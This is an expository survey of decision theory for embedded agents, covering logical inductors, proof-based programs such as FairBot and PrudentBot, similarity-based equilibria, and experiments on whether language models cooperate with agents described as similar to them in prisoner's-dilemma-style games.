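A critic in *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic* argued that avoiding spurious counterfactuals is weak evidence for a formal system. Spurious counterfactuals arise because proof-based agents use the material conditional in place of a counterfactual, so almost any other system would avoid them. The critic wanted a philosophical argument for the model instead. Taylor replied that the model was meant to show precisely how an agent can have choices while believing that those choices match the output of a particular machine. The critic thought even this claimed too much, because an agent can model a situation as if it had free will without believing that it does, just as someone can round numbers in a calculation without believing they are whole.

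Another reader asked what linear logic adds and worried that it might make logical correlations harder to respect. In Newcomb's problem, an agent needs to apply the fact that its program outputs "one-box" both to the predictor's reasoning and to its own choice of box, which it could not do if it could use that fact only once. Taylor's model avoids this by treating ITookFive, ITookTen and the machine's output as ordinary facts that the agent can reuse. In the twin problem, an agent that cooperates learns that M returns "cooperate" and can apply this to the second machine running M, so it gets 10. Taylor also said the model needs no infinite proof search and deals more neatly with decisions that take several steps.

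The model made Taylor less worried that nonrealism prevents one agent from judging another's choices, and more worried about policy-dependent source code. An agent that supposes that its code is different must treat its environment as a collection of deterministic universes, one for each history its code might have had, whereas the linear-logic model needs only one universe. Taylor was still not confident in nonrealism, but later said that policy-dependent source code works less well than it first seemed to.

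## Agents that learn to predict their own actions

An agent that reasons by proof can be misled by a proof about its own action. It could instead learn from experience how likely it is to take each action and how much reward each one tends to bring. In the five-and-ten problem, such an agent has to learn the value of a bill it may never take. The twin prisoner's dilemma requires it to learn that its copy makes the same choice it does. Learning takes repetition, so researchers usually let these agents face the same problem many times.

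### Prices for mathematical statements

Standard probability theory assumes a reasoner that knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. Such a reasoner gives "my program outputs 5" a probability of 0 or 1, but a program with limited computing time may be unable to work out which. Garrabrant and several colleagues designed logical inductors for this situation. These are algorithms that assign probabilities to mathematical statements and revise them as they compute for longer.

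The inductor works like a betting market in which traders can buy and sell shares in any statement. A share pays $1 if the statement proves true and nothing if it proves false, so its price serves as the statement's probability. Each trader is an efficient program, and a separate process keeps proving theorems. The inductor sets prices so that no efficient trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

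Suppose half the binary digits of π are 1s and no efficient program can predict which ones. If the inductor kept pricing "this digit is 1" at $0.40, a trader could buy a share for every digit and gain an average of $0.10 on each. The inductor can prevent this only if its price approaches $0.50.

The market can also price statements about an agent that uses its prices to make decisions. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) describes an agent that faces the five-and-ten problem repeatedly. Each time, it looks up the expected payoff conditional on taking each bill and takes the bill with the higher one. With some logical inductors, the agent takes the five every time instead of learning to take the ten.

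### Bets on the ten that never pay out

The failure involves conditional bets, which the market cancels if their condition is false. A trader can build one from ordinary shares. Suppose a share in "the agent takes the ten" costs $0.10, and a share in "the agent takes the ten and gets nothing" costs $0.09. These prices imply a 0.9 probability of getting nothing if the agent takes the ten. A trader buys one share in the second statement and sells 0.9 of a share in the first, so the sale pays for the purchase. If the agent takes the five, both shares are worthless and the trader breaks even. If the agent takes the ten and gets $10, the trader owes $0.90.

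Garrabrant's argument then runs as follows:

1. One trader starts with most of the money in the market, so the others cannot move prices much.
2. This trader bets that the agent will get 5 if it takes the five and nothing if it takes the ten.
3. The bets push the two conditional expected payoffs to 5 and 0.
4. The agent takes the five and gets 5.
5. The trader was right about the five, and the market cancels the bets about the ten.
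6. The trader has lost no money, so it can do the same in the next round.

A hostile trader can trick the agent indefinitely, even though nobody can exploit a logical inductor, because that guarantee only limits what traders can win from the market, and this trader wins nothing. The $5 that the agent misses in each round is not a trading loss. After 1,000 rounds, the agent has $5,000 less than it could have had, while the trader still has the money it started with. An honest trader can't profit by correcting the price either, because the market also cancels any bet that the ten pays 10.

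One reader suggested having the market always assign each action at least a small probability. That would keep the agent from dividing by zero, but another participant pointed out that it wouldn't make the hostile trader lose any money. The market cancels the trader's bets whenever the agent takes the five, whatever probability it had assigned to the ten. The trader loses money only if the agent sometimes takes the ten.

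In this simple version, an inductor that gives probability 1 to everything already proved and respects the basic rules of logic can use the universe program's code to rule out "the agent takes the ten and gets nothing". The obstacle remains when the agent can't prove what its actions would lead to and has to generalise from experience. The hostile trader is also a worst case, so the argument doesn't show how often an ordinary market would fail in this way.

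### Taking the ten at random

Garrabrant considers fixing this with exploration, where the agent takes each bill at random 1% of the time and otherwise follows the market. Even if the agent starts out preferring the five, it takes the ten about 10 times in 1,000 rounds. Each time, it gets $10 and the hostile trader loses money. Eventually the trader can't keep the price down, and the agent starts to choose the ten deliberately. It still takes the five 1% of the time, so it averages (0.99 × 10) + (0.01 × 5) = $9.95 a round.

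Losing $0.05 a round is a small loss, but exploration is much more dangerous when one option is ruinous. If an agent faces such an option in 1,000 decisions and takes it at random 1% of the time, the chance that it avoids the option every time is about 1 in 23,000.

Garrabrant is more concerned that exploring changes what the agent measures. An agent that explores can take the ten either because it expects the ten to be worth more or because its exploration rule selected it. These two ways of choosing may need different amounts of computing time, and one may be easier for others to predict.

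For example, suppose the agent keeps the bill it takes and also receives $100 times the probability a predictor assigned to its taking the five. The predictor knows only what the agent knows, so it can't tell when the agent will explore. An agent that usually takes the five averages $104.05, and one that usually takes the ten averages $10.95. But within a round, the prediction is the same whichever bill the agent takes. In its random trials, the agent therefore gets $5 more when it takes the ten, so it learns to take the ten.

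### Exploring against a copy

The same thing happens in a repeated prisoner's dilemma if two copies explore independently. Suppose each copy takes each action at random 1% of the time. The table shows the average payoffs one copy would find in its past rounds.

| What both copies choose deliberately | Average when it cooperated | Average when it defected |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 9.9 | 10.9 |
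| Defect | 0.1 | 1.1 |

In both rows, defecting appears to yield 1 more. When the copies usually cooperate, nearly all of one copy's random defections happen in rounds where the other cooperates. Both copies therefore learn to defect, and they average 1.09 a round instead of the 9.91 they would get by usually cooperating. Garrabrant describes this outcome for an agent facing an opponent of similar power that tries to imitate it.

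An agent sees a strong correlation between its action and its copy's while it doesn't know what it will deliberately choose. If it thinks the copies are equally likely to both settle on cooperating or both settle on defecting, it expects their actions to match 98% of the time. Once it has learned which choice they settled on, its own random departure from that choice is no evidence about the other copy.

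Exact twins could avoid this problem by using the same pseudorandom numbers. They would then explore in the same rounds, so each would record a payoff of 10 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. A predictor powerful enough to foresee the agent's random choices would also preserve the correlation. But two otherwise identical programs would lose it if they drew different random numbers.

Garrabrant's second obstacle concerns an agent that knows something a powerful predictor doesn't. Suppose a fair coin gives the agent a 0 or a 1. On a 1, the agent gets an extra $100 if the predictor expects that it would have taken the five on a 0. The best policy is to take the five on a 0 and the ten on a 1, which pays $57.50 on average. But on a 0, the agent gains nothing from the prediction, so it takes the ten, and on a 1, it can no longer affect what it would have done on a 0. It therefore always gets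 $10.

A UDT agent could choose the better policy before seeing the number. Garrabrant knew of no way to do this with a logical inductor, because its beliefs don't come from a fixed starting point it could return to. This obstacle doesn't arise in the five-and-ten or twin problems.

### Testing what hypotheses promise

Another approach avoids estimating the value of untaken actions. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, motivate this with a choice between two options. The first pays 0.5. The second pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew every logical fact would know which option it would choose, and would then prefer the other. Whenever an agent takes the first option, it seems to have missed a payoff of 1, but it would have received 0 by taking the second.

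The theory judges an agent only by the rewards it actually receives, which lie between 0 and 1. In each round, the agent makes a choice and estimates its reward. It also considers many hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. A rational agent must meet two conditions:

- In the long run, its estimates are not higher on average than its rewards.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must have reason to reject it. It has to test the hypothesis by following its recommendations, and the total shortfall between promises and rewards must grow without limit.

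Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build such an agent using an auction. Each hypothesis bids the reward it predicts, but can't bid more than its current wealth. The highest bidder chooses the option, pays its bid and collects the reward, so a hypothesis that repeatedly overestimates rewards runs out of money. The agent gives every hypothesis a small allowance so each one can eventually be tested again. The total allowance per round shrinks towards zero, which limits the reward lost to these repeated tests.

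In the five-and-ten problem, let taking the ten give a reward of 1 and taking the five a reward of 0.5. One hypothesis recommends the ten and promises a reward of 1. Taking the ten yields 1 in every test, so the agent can reject this hypothesis only finitely many times, and its estimate must settle at 1. The agent's estimates can't be too high in the long run, so its average reward must also approach 1. It therefore takes the ten in a share of rounds that approaches 100%.

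A false belief that the ten pays nothing can survive in Garrabrant's market because the agent never tests it. In the auction, a hypothesis that predicts a low reward for taking the ten can't stop another from predicting a higher one and winning, which leads the agent to take the ten. But the agent also has to test false predictions of high rewards from bad options. These tests become rarer, but the theory considers each round separately and so leaves out any permanent damage they might do. Its guarantees also hold only in the long run, so they don't cover how well an agent will do in its first thousand choices.

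Two of these agents playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma may or may not learn to cooperate. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such agents can approach any pattern of play that gives each player more than it could guarantee for itself. A player here can guarantee itself 1 by defecting, so the agents could learn mutual cooperation, but they could also learn a pattern of 99% mutual defection and 1% mutual cooperation, which gives each an average reward of 1.09. The threat of later punishment doesn't explain any cooperation, since under the theory each agent aims to maximise only the current round's reward.

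Exact copies that run the same tests at the same time do better, because a hypothesis that recommends cooperating and predicts the reward for mutual cooperation is then always right. By the argument used for the ten-dollar bill, both learn to cooperate. Oesterheld and colleagues similarly show that their agents learn to take one box in Newcomb's problem, and note that these agents generally act as EDT recommends.

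### Predicting oneself as part of the world

A theory of learning can also determine what an agent should do in an early round if it specifies the agent's starting beliefs. A Bayesian agent weights many hypotheses and raises the weights of those that predict well. These hypotheses usually describe only the agent's environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses hypotheses that describe a whole "universe", including the agent. Each hypothesis assigns probabilities to the agent's next action as well as to its next observation.

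The agent treats its own action as evidence about which universe it is in:

```
weight of a universe, given action a
    = earlier weight × P(a in that universe) / P(a overall)
```

To evaluate an action, the agent updates the weights in this way, predicts what will follow, and calculates the expected payoff. This is a form of EDT. If the agent updated only on observations, it would follow CDT instead. Meulemans and colleagues reject that option because the agent would then ignore the evidence its choice gives about similar agents.

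With the usual payoffs, the Bayesian agent cooperates if it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that its opponent is an exact copy. An FDT agent that is unsure whether its twin runs the same function has the same threshold. But the Bayesian agent doesn't need to suppose that its program returned a different action, because it is uncertain which program it is running.

### Copies that have to discover each other

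Meulemans and colleagues analyze a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each agent cares only about the current round. The agents are copies with the same starting beliefs, but they don't know they are copies. They always take the same action, and each time they do, they become more confident that they are alike.

For example, suppose each starts with a 2% belief that the other is a copy, and thinks an unrelated opponent would have a 50% chance of defecting in each of the first three rounds. With payoffs of 10 for the other's cooperation and 1 for defecting, their beliefs change as follows:

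| Rounds of mutual defection so far | Probability that the other is a copy | Next choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | Defect |
| 1 | 3.9% | Defect |
| 2 | 7.5% | Defect |
| 3 | 14% | Cooperate |

From then on they always cooperate. But if they had started out thinking that 20% of unrelated opponents would defect forever, their belief could never have risen above 9.3% while both defected. They need 10% to cooperate, so they would have defected in every round. The same two programs can therefore learn to cooperate or to defect, depending on their starting beliefs.

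Meulemans and colleagues argue that an agent's starting beliefs should favour copies, because a universe with two copies of one program is simpler to describe than a universe with two different programs. They prove that an agent that considers simpler universes more likely, in a certain standard way, always has beliefs that connect its policy to its environment. But the proof doesn't show that this connection is strong enough to make any particular pair of twins cooperate.

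The method also doesn't distinguish a shared program from other reasons for a correlation. Meulemans and colleagues measure "functional similarity" by how much an agent can learn about its environment from its own policy, and acknowledge that the measure could reflect something other than similar programs. An agent that believed in the cat-loving parasite could therefore refuse to pet a kitten, as an ordinary EDT agent does.

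### Where the agents end up

The main theorems assume a "grain of truth", which in the simplest case means that the agent gives positive weight to the actual universe, including itself. Its predictions then converge to the truth. Meulemans and colleagues prove that if such agents keep playing a game and can see one another's actions, they come arbitrarily close to a subjective embedded equilibrium. This has two conditions:

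- Each agent's policy is best according to its own beliefs, when it treats its action as evidence.
- Each agent correctly predicts what actually happens.

In a Nash equilibrium, the standard solution in game theory, no player can gain by changing its policy while the others keep theirs. Mutual cooperation is not a Nash equilibrium, because a player who defected alone would raise its payoff to 11, but it can be a subjective embedded equilibrium, because each agent may believe that if it defected, its twin would too. If all the agents have identical beliefs about the whole game, they approach an embedded equilibrium, in which they also agree on what any change of action would imply.

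The grain of truth is hard to achieve because when one agent adds another's policy to its hypotheses, its own best policy may change. The other agent then has to revise its hypotheses and may change its policy too, and so on. Meulemans and colleagues avoid this regress with an oracle that answers questions about the predictions of agents that use the same oracle. The oracle may answer at random where a definite answer would contradict itself. For instance, a program might ask the oracle whether the program is more likely than not to output 1, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. The oracle can be consistent in this case only if it answers yes or no with equal probability.

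Every agent must have access to this same oracle, which no real computer could run. Meulemans and colleagues expect practical approximations to violate the grain-of-truth condition, and they don't know how much of the theory would still hold.

### Actions the agent almost never takes

To avoid dividing by zero when it conditions on an action, the agent must give every action a positive probability after every possible history. It can do this by including among its hypotheses one universe in which everything happens at random. But as the agent learns that it always cooperates, the probability it gives to defecting may fall towards zero. To define its beliefs about defecting in the limit, Meulemans and colleagues use a sequence of beliefs that each give every action a positive probability, and take the limit of the conditional probabilities.

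In the twin problem, if both agents cooperate with probability 1 − e and both defect with probability e, then each is certain to defect if the other does, however small e becomes. In the limit as e approaches 0, cooperating yields 10 and defecting yields 1, so both cooperate.

A different sequence gives the opposite answer. Suppose each agent defects with probability e, independently of the other. As e shrinks to zero, both again become certain to cooperate. But if one defects, the other now cooperates with probability 1 − e, so in the limit the expected payoff of defecting is 11. The two sequences lead to the same behaviour and differ only in the expected payoff of defecting, which neither agent does in the limit. Observing endless cooperation therefore can't show which sequence is right, so the agent's answer has to come from its starting beliefs.

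The same weakness appears in the five-and-ten problem if the agent must learn what each bill pays. Meulemans and colleagues prove that in their general setting, where rewards are part of what agents observe, suitable beliefs can make any set of deterministic policies a subjective embedded equilibrium. An agent could take the five forever, correctly predicting a payoff of 5 each time, because it believes the ten pays nothing. If it already knows what each bill pays, it takes the ten.

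Bayesian agents do have some reason to experiment. Suppose an agent values each round 1% less than the one before, and believes that the ten pays either 10 every time or nothing every time. It will try the ten if it thinks there is at least about a 1% chance that the ten pays 10, since it could then keep taking it. But if it believes that a bad ten would also leave it with nothing in every later round, it will try the ten only if it thinks the chance of a good outcome is above 50%. An agent that puts this chance at 40% would keep taking the five, so it would never learn that the ten was good, even if it was.

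Treating actions as evidence may make such traps worse, because an agent could believe that merely departing from its usual policy is evidence of low rewards in its universe. Meulemans and colleagues suggest adapting more active exploration methods, such as Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and acts as though it were true. They warn that random exploration can also permanently disable an agent, and they leave open how to explore safely.

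## Twins that are similar but not identical

Two agents can reason alike without running the same program. Different people may have written them, or one may have more computing power. Such an agent can't rely on identical code to infer its twin's choice, and an FDT agent may defect if the two approximate FDT in different ways. Cooperation then needs some other basis, such as a proof about the other program, a belief that the two choices are partly linked, or a measurement of how similar the programs are.

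### Proving that the other program will cooperate

Suppose each program can read the other's source code before it chooses. The simplest cooperative program cooperates only if the other's code is identical to its own. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, call this program CliqueBot. No defector can take advantage of it, but two CliqueBots will defect against each other if their code differs, even in ways that don't affect what they do.

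Barasz and colleagues replace the comparison of code with a search for a proof. They call the resulting program FairBot:

```
FairBot(X):
    if Peano arithmetic proves "X cooperates with FairBot":
        cooperate
    otherwise:
        defect
```

If Peano arithmetic is sound, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, as do two copies of the earlier program that looks for a short proof of its opponent's cooperation. Slepnev first showed this, and the proof works even if the two FairBots have different code. Let A be "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2" and B be "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1".

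1. By FairBot 2's code, if A is provable, B is true.
2. By FairBot 1's code, if B is provable, A is true.
3. If "A and B" is provable, A and B are each provable.
4. By steps 1 and 2, both are then true. So if "A and B" is provable, it is true.
5. The system can carry out this reasoning itself, so by Löb's theorem it proves "A and B".

Each FairBot therefore finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and both get 10. The two FairBots can be written in different programming languages. They can even search for proofs in different formal systems, as long as both systems share a part strong enough for the argument.

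FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, and so gets 10 when it could have had 11. PrudentBot avoids this by adding a condition:

```
PrudentBot(X):
    if Peano arithmetic proves "X cooperates with PrudentBot"
       and PA+1 proves "X defects against DefectBot":
        cooperate
    otherwise:
        defect
```

DefectBot always defects, so the new condition tests whether X defects against a program that never cooperates. CooperateBot fails this test, and FairBot passes. PA+1 is Peano arithmetic with an extra axiom stating that Peano arithmetic is consistent. PrudentBot needs this axiom to prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot defects only if Peano arithmetic has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. An inconsistent system would contain such a proof, and Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency.

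The table gives the payoff to the program in each row.

| | Exact copy | FairBot | CooperateBot | DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CliqueBot** | 10 | 1 | 11 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| **PrudentBot** | 10 | 10 | 11 | 1 |

These programs reason differently from an EDT or FDT agent facing a copy. FairBot chooses based on what it can prove about the other program, without comparing the payoffs of cooperating and defecting or considering what its own action implies. It therefore cooperates with CooperateBot, even though CooperateBot's choice has no connection to its own. An EDT or FDT agent that recognised CooperateBot would defect. PrudentBot also defects, but only because its programmers gave it a rule that has this result.

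The person who submits the program compares the payoffs. Against FairBot, submitting DefectBot earns 1 and submitting another FairBot earns 10. FairBot reads whatever program it faces, and a cooperative program physically causes it to cooperate, so even a causal decision theorist would submit FairBot. The argument doesn't depend on a logical correlation between the two choices, but it requires each program to see all of the other's code and prove something definite about it.

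### Believing in a partial link

*Entangled equilibria and the twin prisoners dilemma* considers players who think their choices are linked but aren't sure that they match. The essay uses a prisoner's dilemma that pays 2 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 3, and the cooperator gets 0. If player 1 cooperates with probability p and player 2 with probability q, player 1's expected payoff is:

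```
2pq + 3(1 − p)q + (1 − p)(1 − q)  =  1 + 2q − p
```

Player 1's payoff falls by 1 for each unit increase in p and rises by 2 for each unit increase in q. Suppose Player 1 believes that when it raises p by a small amount e, q rises by k × e, where k is the strength of the link. It then expects its payoff to change by (2k − 1) × e, so it should cooperate more often if k is above 1/2 and less often if k is below 1/2.

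In the essay's main example, both players believe k is 2/3. Each expects to gain e/3 from every small increase in its probability of cooperating, whatever the current probabilities, so they can settle only where both cooperate with certainty. This is an entangled equilibrium, a pair of probabilities from which neither player expects to gain by a small change, given how it thinks the other's probability would move. If both believed k was 0, they would reach the usual Nash equilibrium, where both defect.

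With payoffs of 10, 11, 1 and 0, the formula becomes 1 + 10q − p, so the threshold for cooperating is a link of 0.1. This agrees with EDT's threshold, a match probability of 0.55, because at that probability the twin is 0.1 more likely to cooperate if the agent cooperates than if it defects.

The players can also disagree about the link. In the essay's other example, the strength of the link depends on the gap d between p and q. Player 1 believes that it is 1 − d², and player 2 believes that it is 1 − d. Player 1 therefore wants to cooperate more whenever the gap is below about 0.71, but player 2 does so only when it is below 0.5. There are three equilibria:

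| Player 1 cooperates | Player 2 cooperates | Player 1's payoff | Player 2's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 2 | 2 |
| 100% | 50% | 1 | 2.5 |
| 71% | 0% | 0.29 | 2.41 |

The player who believes in the stronger link can do badly. In the last row, player 1 would get more from mutual defection, but it still believes that if it cooperated less, player 2 would too. That belief is false because player 2 is already certain to defect.

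Entangled equilibria take such beliefs as given, whether or not they are accurate. *Conditions for superrationality motivated cooperation* raises the objection that two agents' decisions don't become logically dependent just because the agents believe they are. If both cooperate because of a mistaken belief, either could have got more by defecting. Whether the belief is justified depends on how the agents came to hold it.

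Philosophers had looked for solutions of this kind before. In *Dependency Equilibria*, Spohn (2007) introduced an equilibrium in which a player's beliefs about the other player can vary with the act they are considering. Spohn aimed to show that cooperating in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma can be rational.

### Choosing a policy that responds to similarity

In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023), two people, called principals, each submit a policy to play on their behalf. Before acting, each policy sees a single number that measures how different the two policies are, instead of relying on a belief about their similarity. This reveals much less than showing each policy the other's code.

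In the simplest example, each player's policy is a threshold, and the player cooperates if the reported difference is no higher than that threshold. The reported difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise, drawn separately for each player and spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the thresholds are 0.5 and 0.75, each player's reported difference is 0.25 plus noise, so the first player cooperates 25% of the time and the second 50%.

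If both thresholds are 1, both policies always cooperate. Suppose one principal tries to take advantage of this by lowering its threshold to 0.9. The gap becomes 0.1. Its own policy now cooperates 80% of the time, and the other cooperates 90% of the time. With the usual payoffs, the principal gets:

```
(10 × 0.9) + (1 × 0.2)  =  9.2
```

That is less than the 10 it had before. A policy that defects more often is also less similar to the other policy, and the other responds by defecting more. Neither principal can gain by changing its threshold, so mutual cooperation is an ordinary Nash equilibrium between the principals. There are other equilibria, such as both principals choosing thresholds of 0 and always defecting, or both choosing 0.5 and cooperating half the time.

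Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues prove that, with a suitable measure of difference, the principals can sustain any outcome that gives each of them at least what it could guarantee for itself. Some of these outcomes are unequal, but in games like the prisoner's dilemma, the best equilibrium gives both players the same payoff if the measure treats them alike, rates exact copies as the most similar, and gives little information when the difference is large. Otherwise, the principal getting less could submit a copy of the other's policy.

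The cooperative equilibria are hard to learn from scratch. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues trained pairs of neural networks on a more complex prisoner's dilemma, in which full cooperation gives each player −1 and full defection gives each −5. The networks took turns learning the best response to each other. All 26 runs that began with random networks ended at or near mutual defection. If one network's policy ignores similarity, the best response is to defect, so the other network would not score higher by basing its choice on similarity than by always defecting.

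In another 28 runs, the networks first practised against copies of themselves and against random opponents, and learned to cooperate with the copies and defect against the random opponents. After this stage the pairs cooperated almost fully with each other, but they cooperated less once they trained against each other. Of the 28 pairs, 26 settled on partial cooperation, and the average payoff across all the runs was about −2.8.

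This approach avoids the dispute between CDT and its rivals by considering only the principals' choices. A principal's choice of policy causally affects the similarity score that the other policy receives, so CDT also favours a cooperative policy. The dispute returns if an agent learns its similarity score and is then free to choose, because defecting at that point can't change the score.

### Telling language models how similar they are

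Language models are often similar but not identical. Many share training data, and two agents may use the same model. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tests how nine models respond to a stated degree of similarity.

Each model played a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 2, 0, 3 and 1, as in the example of entangled players. Kundu and colleagues instructed it to maximise its own points and gave it a percentage for how similar the other agent's decision-making was, defined as how similarly the two reason and reach conclusions when facing the same strategic problem. The other agent saw the same information. They dropped an earlier wording, which stated only that the model was "X% similar to your opponent", because models interpreted it differently.

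The experiment tested similarity levels from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, with ten samples of each decision. When the instructions didn't mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time.

| Model | Cooperation as the stated similarity rises |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B | None at 0%, then an abrupt switch to full cooperation |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 | None at 0%, then a more gradual rise to full cooperation |
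| Qwen 3.5 27B | None at 0%, full cooperation at 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Peaks at 70% when similarity is 80%, then falls to none |
| GPT-5.4 mini | None at any level |
| GPT-4o | Mixes both actions at every level, cooperating slightly more as similarity rises |

The six models in the first three rows began to cooperate fully at a similarity of between 60% and 80%. A model comparing expected payoffs might switch at 50% or 75%, depending on what it assumes the other agent does when it doesn't match. Let s be the stated similarity, and suppose the other agent reaches the same conclusion with probability s. If it otherwise defects, cooperating yields 2s and defecting yields 1, so cooperating is better above 50%. If it otherwise does the opposite, defecting yields 3 − 2s, so cooperating is better only above 75%. The models usually assumed that an agent that didn't match would defect. When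 Kundu and colleagues set Gemini to reason at greater length, it switched sharply at around 50%.

Kundu and colleagues defined an equilibrium based on this reasoning. A player considering a change of strategy assumes that the other will make the same change with probability b and otherwise keep their current strategy. At b = 0 this is a symmetric Nash equilibrium, and at b = 1 both players adopt the strategy that is best for them if everyone uses it. If the payoffs are 10 for mutual cooperation, 11 for defecting against a cooperator, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating with a defector, mutual cooperation is the only such equilibrium when b is above 0.1.

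They tested this prediction on five of the models by raising the reward for a partner's cooperation. The threshold should fall to 20% when the reward for mutual cooperation is 5, and to 10% when it is 10. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma started to cooperate at lower similarities, reaching nearly full cooperation at 10% to 30%. GPT-5.4 mini still defected every time. Multiplying all the payoffs by 3 or by 10, which leaves the threshold at 50%, made no real difference.

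The wording of the instructions affected some models' choices more than it should have. When the instructions gave the same information as a percentage of difference, Gemma cooperated only at 0% and Claude Haiku always defected. Gemini and GPT-5.4 mini hardly changed their choices.

The other four games gave mixed results:

- **A three-player public goods game.** Each player can keep a unit or contribute it to a shared pot. Only Gemini cooperated at high rates, from 60% similarity upwards. DeepSeek and Gemma never exceeded 42%, although the calculated threshold is again 50%.
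- **The traveller's dilemma.** Two sellers each gain by slightly undercutting the other. Gemini still responded to similarity much as it had in the prisoner's dilemma, but Gemma cooperated only at 100%, and then only about 60% of the time.
- **The stag hunt.** Two hunters do best by hunting a stag together, but hunting a hare alone is safer. Models often chose the stag anyway, and low similarity put them off.
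- **Chicken.** Two drivers head towards each other, and each prefers the other to swerve. Almost any stated similarity made most models swerve more often.

### The reasons the models gave

Kundu and colleagues had another language model check each chain of reasoning for 17 kinds of justification. Maximising one's own payoff was an important consideration for every model at every level of similarity, while concern for the players' combined payoff was mostly absent. Superrational reasoning became more common as similarity rose, and appeared in up to 96% of the answers. The models therefore seem to have cooperated largely because they thought it would earn them more.

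GPT-5.4 mini tended to treat the other agent as an independent decision-maker. Even at 100% similarity, it relied on the dominance argument and concluded that both would defect. Claude Haiku sometimes did the same. At 80% similarity, one of its answers used that argument, while another calculated an expected payoff of 1.6 for cooperating and 1.4 for defecting. At 100%, it argued that two identical reasoners would both see that defecting dominates.

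Both models chose by dominance and only then used the similarity, to predict that the other agent would do the same. The superrational models first assumed that the choices would probably match, then compared the payoffs of the matching choices. At exactly 50%, where the two actions have equal expected payoffs, Kimi cooperated in one answer and defected in another because defecting was safer.

The models' responses to changes in payoffs are better evidence of what produced their choices than their written reasoning, which isn't always reliable. A mere association between the word "similar" and cooperation wouldn't explain why the models started cooperating at lower similarities when the reward rose.

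### Scores that carry no information

Even so, some models responded to the label alone. Kundu and colleagues told the models that the similarity score came from one of ten sources, including tests of moral judgement, personality and expert knowledge. Two of the sources were sequences of random die rolls or coin tosses that had nothing to do with either model. The instructions encouraged the models to consider how relevant the source was.

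CDT, EDT and FDT all recommend defecting when the score is random, because a random score gives no information about the other agent's choice. Only DeepSeek and Gemma distinguished random scores from meaningful ones, and when the random score was 100%, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67%. Gemini and Claude Haiku cooperated about as much in response to random scores as to meaningful ones. They acted as if the agents' choices were linked, and this kind of unjustified belief can leave a player open to exploitation.

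Models also overestimated their similarity in some cases. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, their answers differed so much that a similarity score based on agreement led them to defect almost every time, for an average payoff of 1.02. When they judged their similarity by reading each other's answers and explanations, they gave higher scores and their average payoff was 1.62. A model that defected against partners using this second method would have received an even higher payoff.

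### Other tests of models facing their own kind

In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) told models either that they were playing "another AI agent" or that they were playing themselves. The second statement was false in the main experiments, which paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 Maverick with Qwen3. In each of 20 rounds, each player received 10 points and could put any number of them into a pot. Each point in the pot gave each player 0.8 points, so a player lost 0.2 points by contributing one and gained 0.8 when the other player did.

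The effect depended on the instructions. When Long and Teplica told both players to prioritise collective welfare, the models contributed between 0.4 and 2.8 points less on average if they were told they were playing themselves. When both players were told to maximise their own payoff, the same information raised average contributions by between 2 and 3.3 points. The increase fits superrational reasoning, but the decrease doesn't. In a second experiment, Long and Teplica reworded the instructions and no longer asked for reasoning or repeated the rules each round. Most of the differences shrank to less than a point, and some changed direction.

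A partner's name may affect a model's choice less than what the model infers from that name. Za, Panos and Čuhel, in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven models. They found that models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with their own as with a correlated copy. Both EDT and superrationality would predict this, since neither gives any special weight to a partner's identity.

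Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation*, tested whether models can discover their similarity to a partner for themselves. Their agents saw records of earlier behaviour instead of a score. When the agents planned their moves optimally, they consistently settled on cooperation in simple social dilemmas. The researchers explain this with embedded equilibria, in which an agent treats its own decision as evidence about a similar partner's decision.

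High cooperation rates alone are weak evidence of such reasoning. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, ran 25 models through 38 games, with some matches between copies of one model and others between different models. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. But most games lasted several rounds, so a player could cooperate simply to avoid retaliation. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54% of the time through the ninth round of ten and never in the last, when nobody could retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time in the last round, but the reasoning of the most cooperative Claude models referred to fairness and mutual benefit.

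### What a model's choice reveals about its decision theory

In the one-shot tests, a model that defects at 100% similarity isn't applying EDT or FDT to the problem as stated, and one that cooperates because the choices will match isn't applying CDT. But EDT, FDT and SIDT all recommend cooperating with an exact copy, so cooperation can't show which of them a model follows. A better test would use a correlation that doesn't come from shared reasoning, like the one between petting a kitten and having a parasite, where EDT and FDT recommend different choices.

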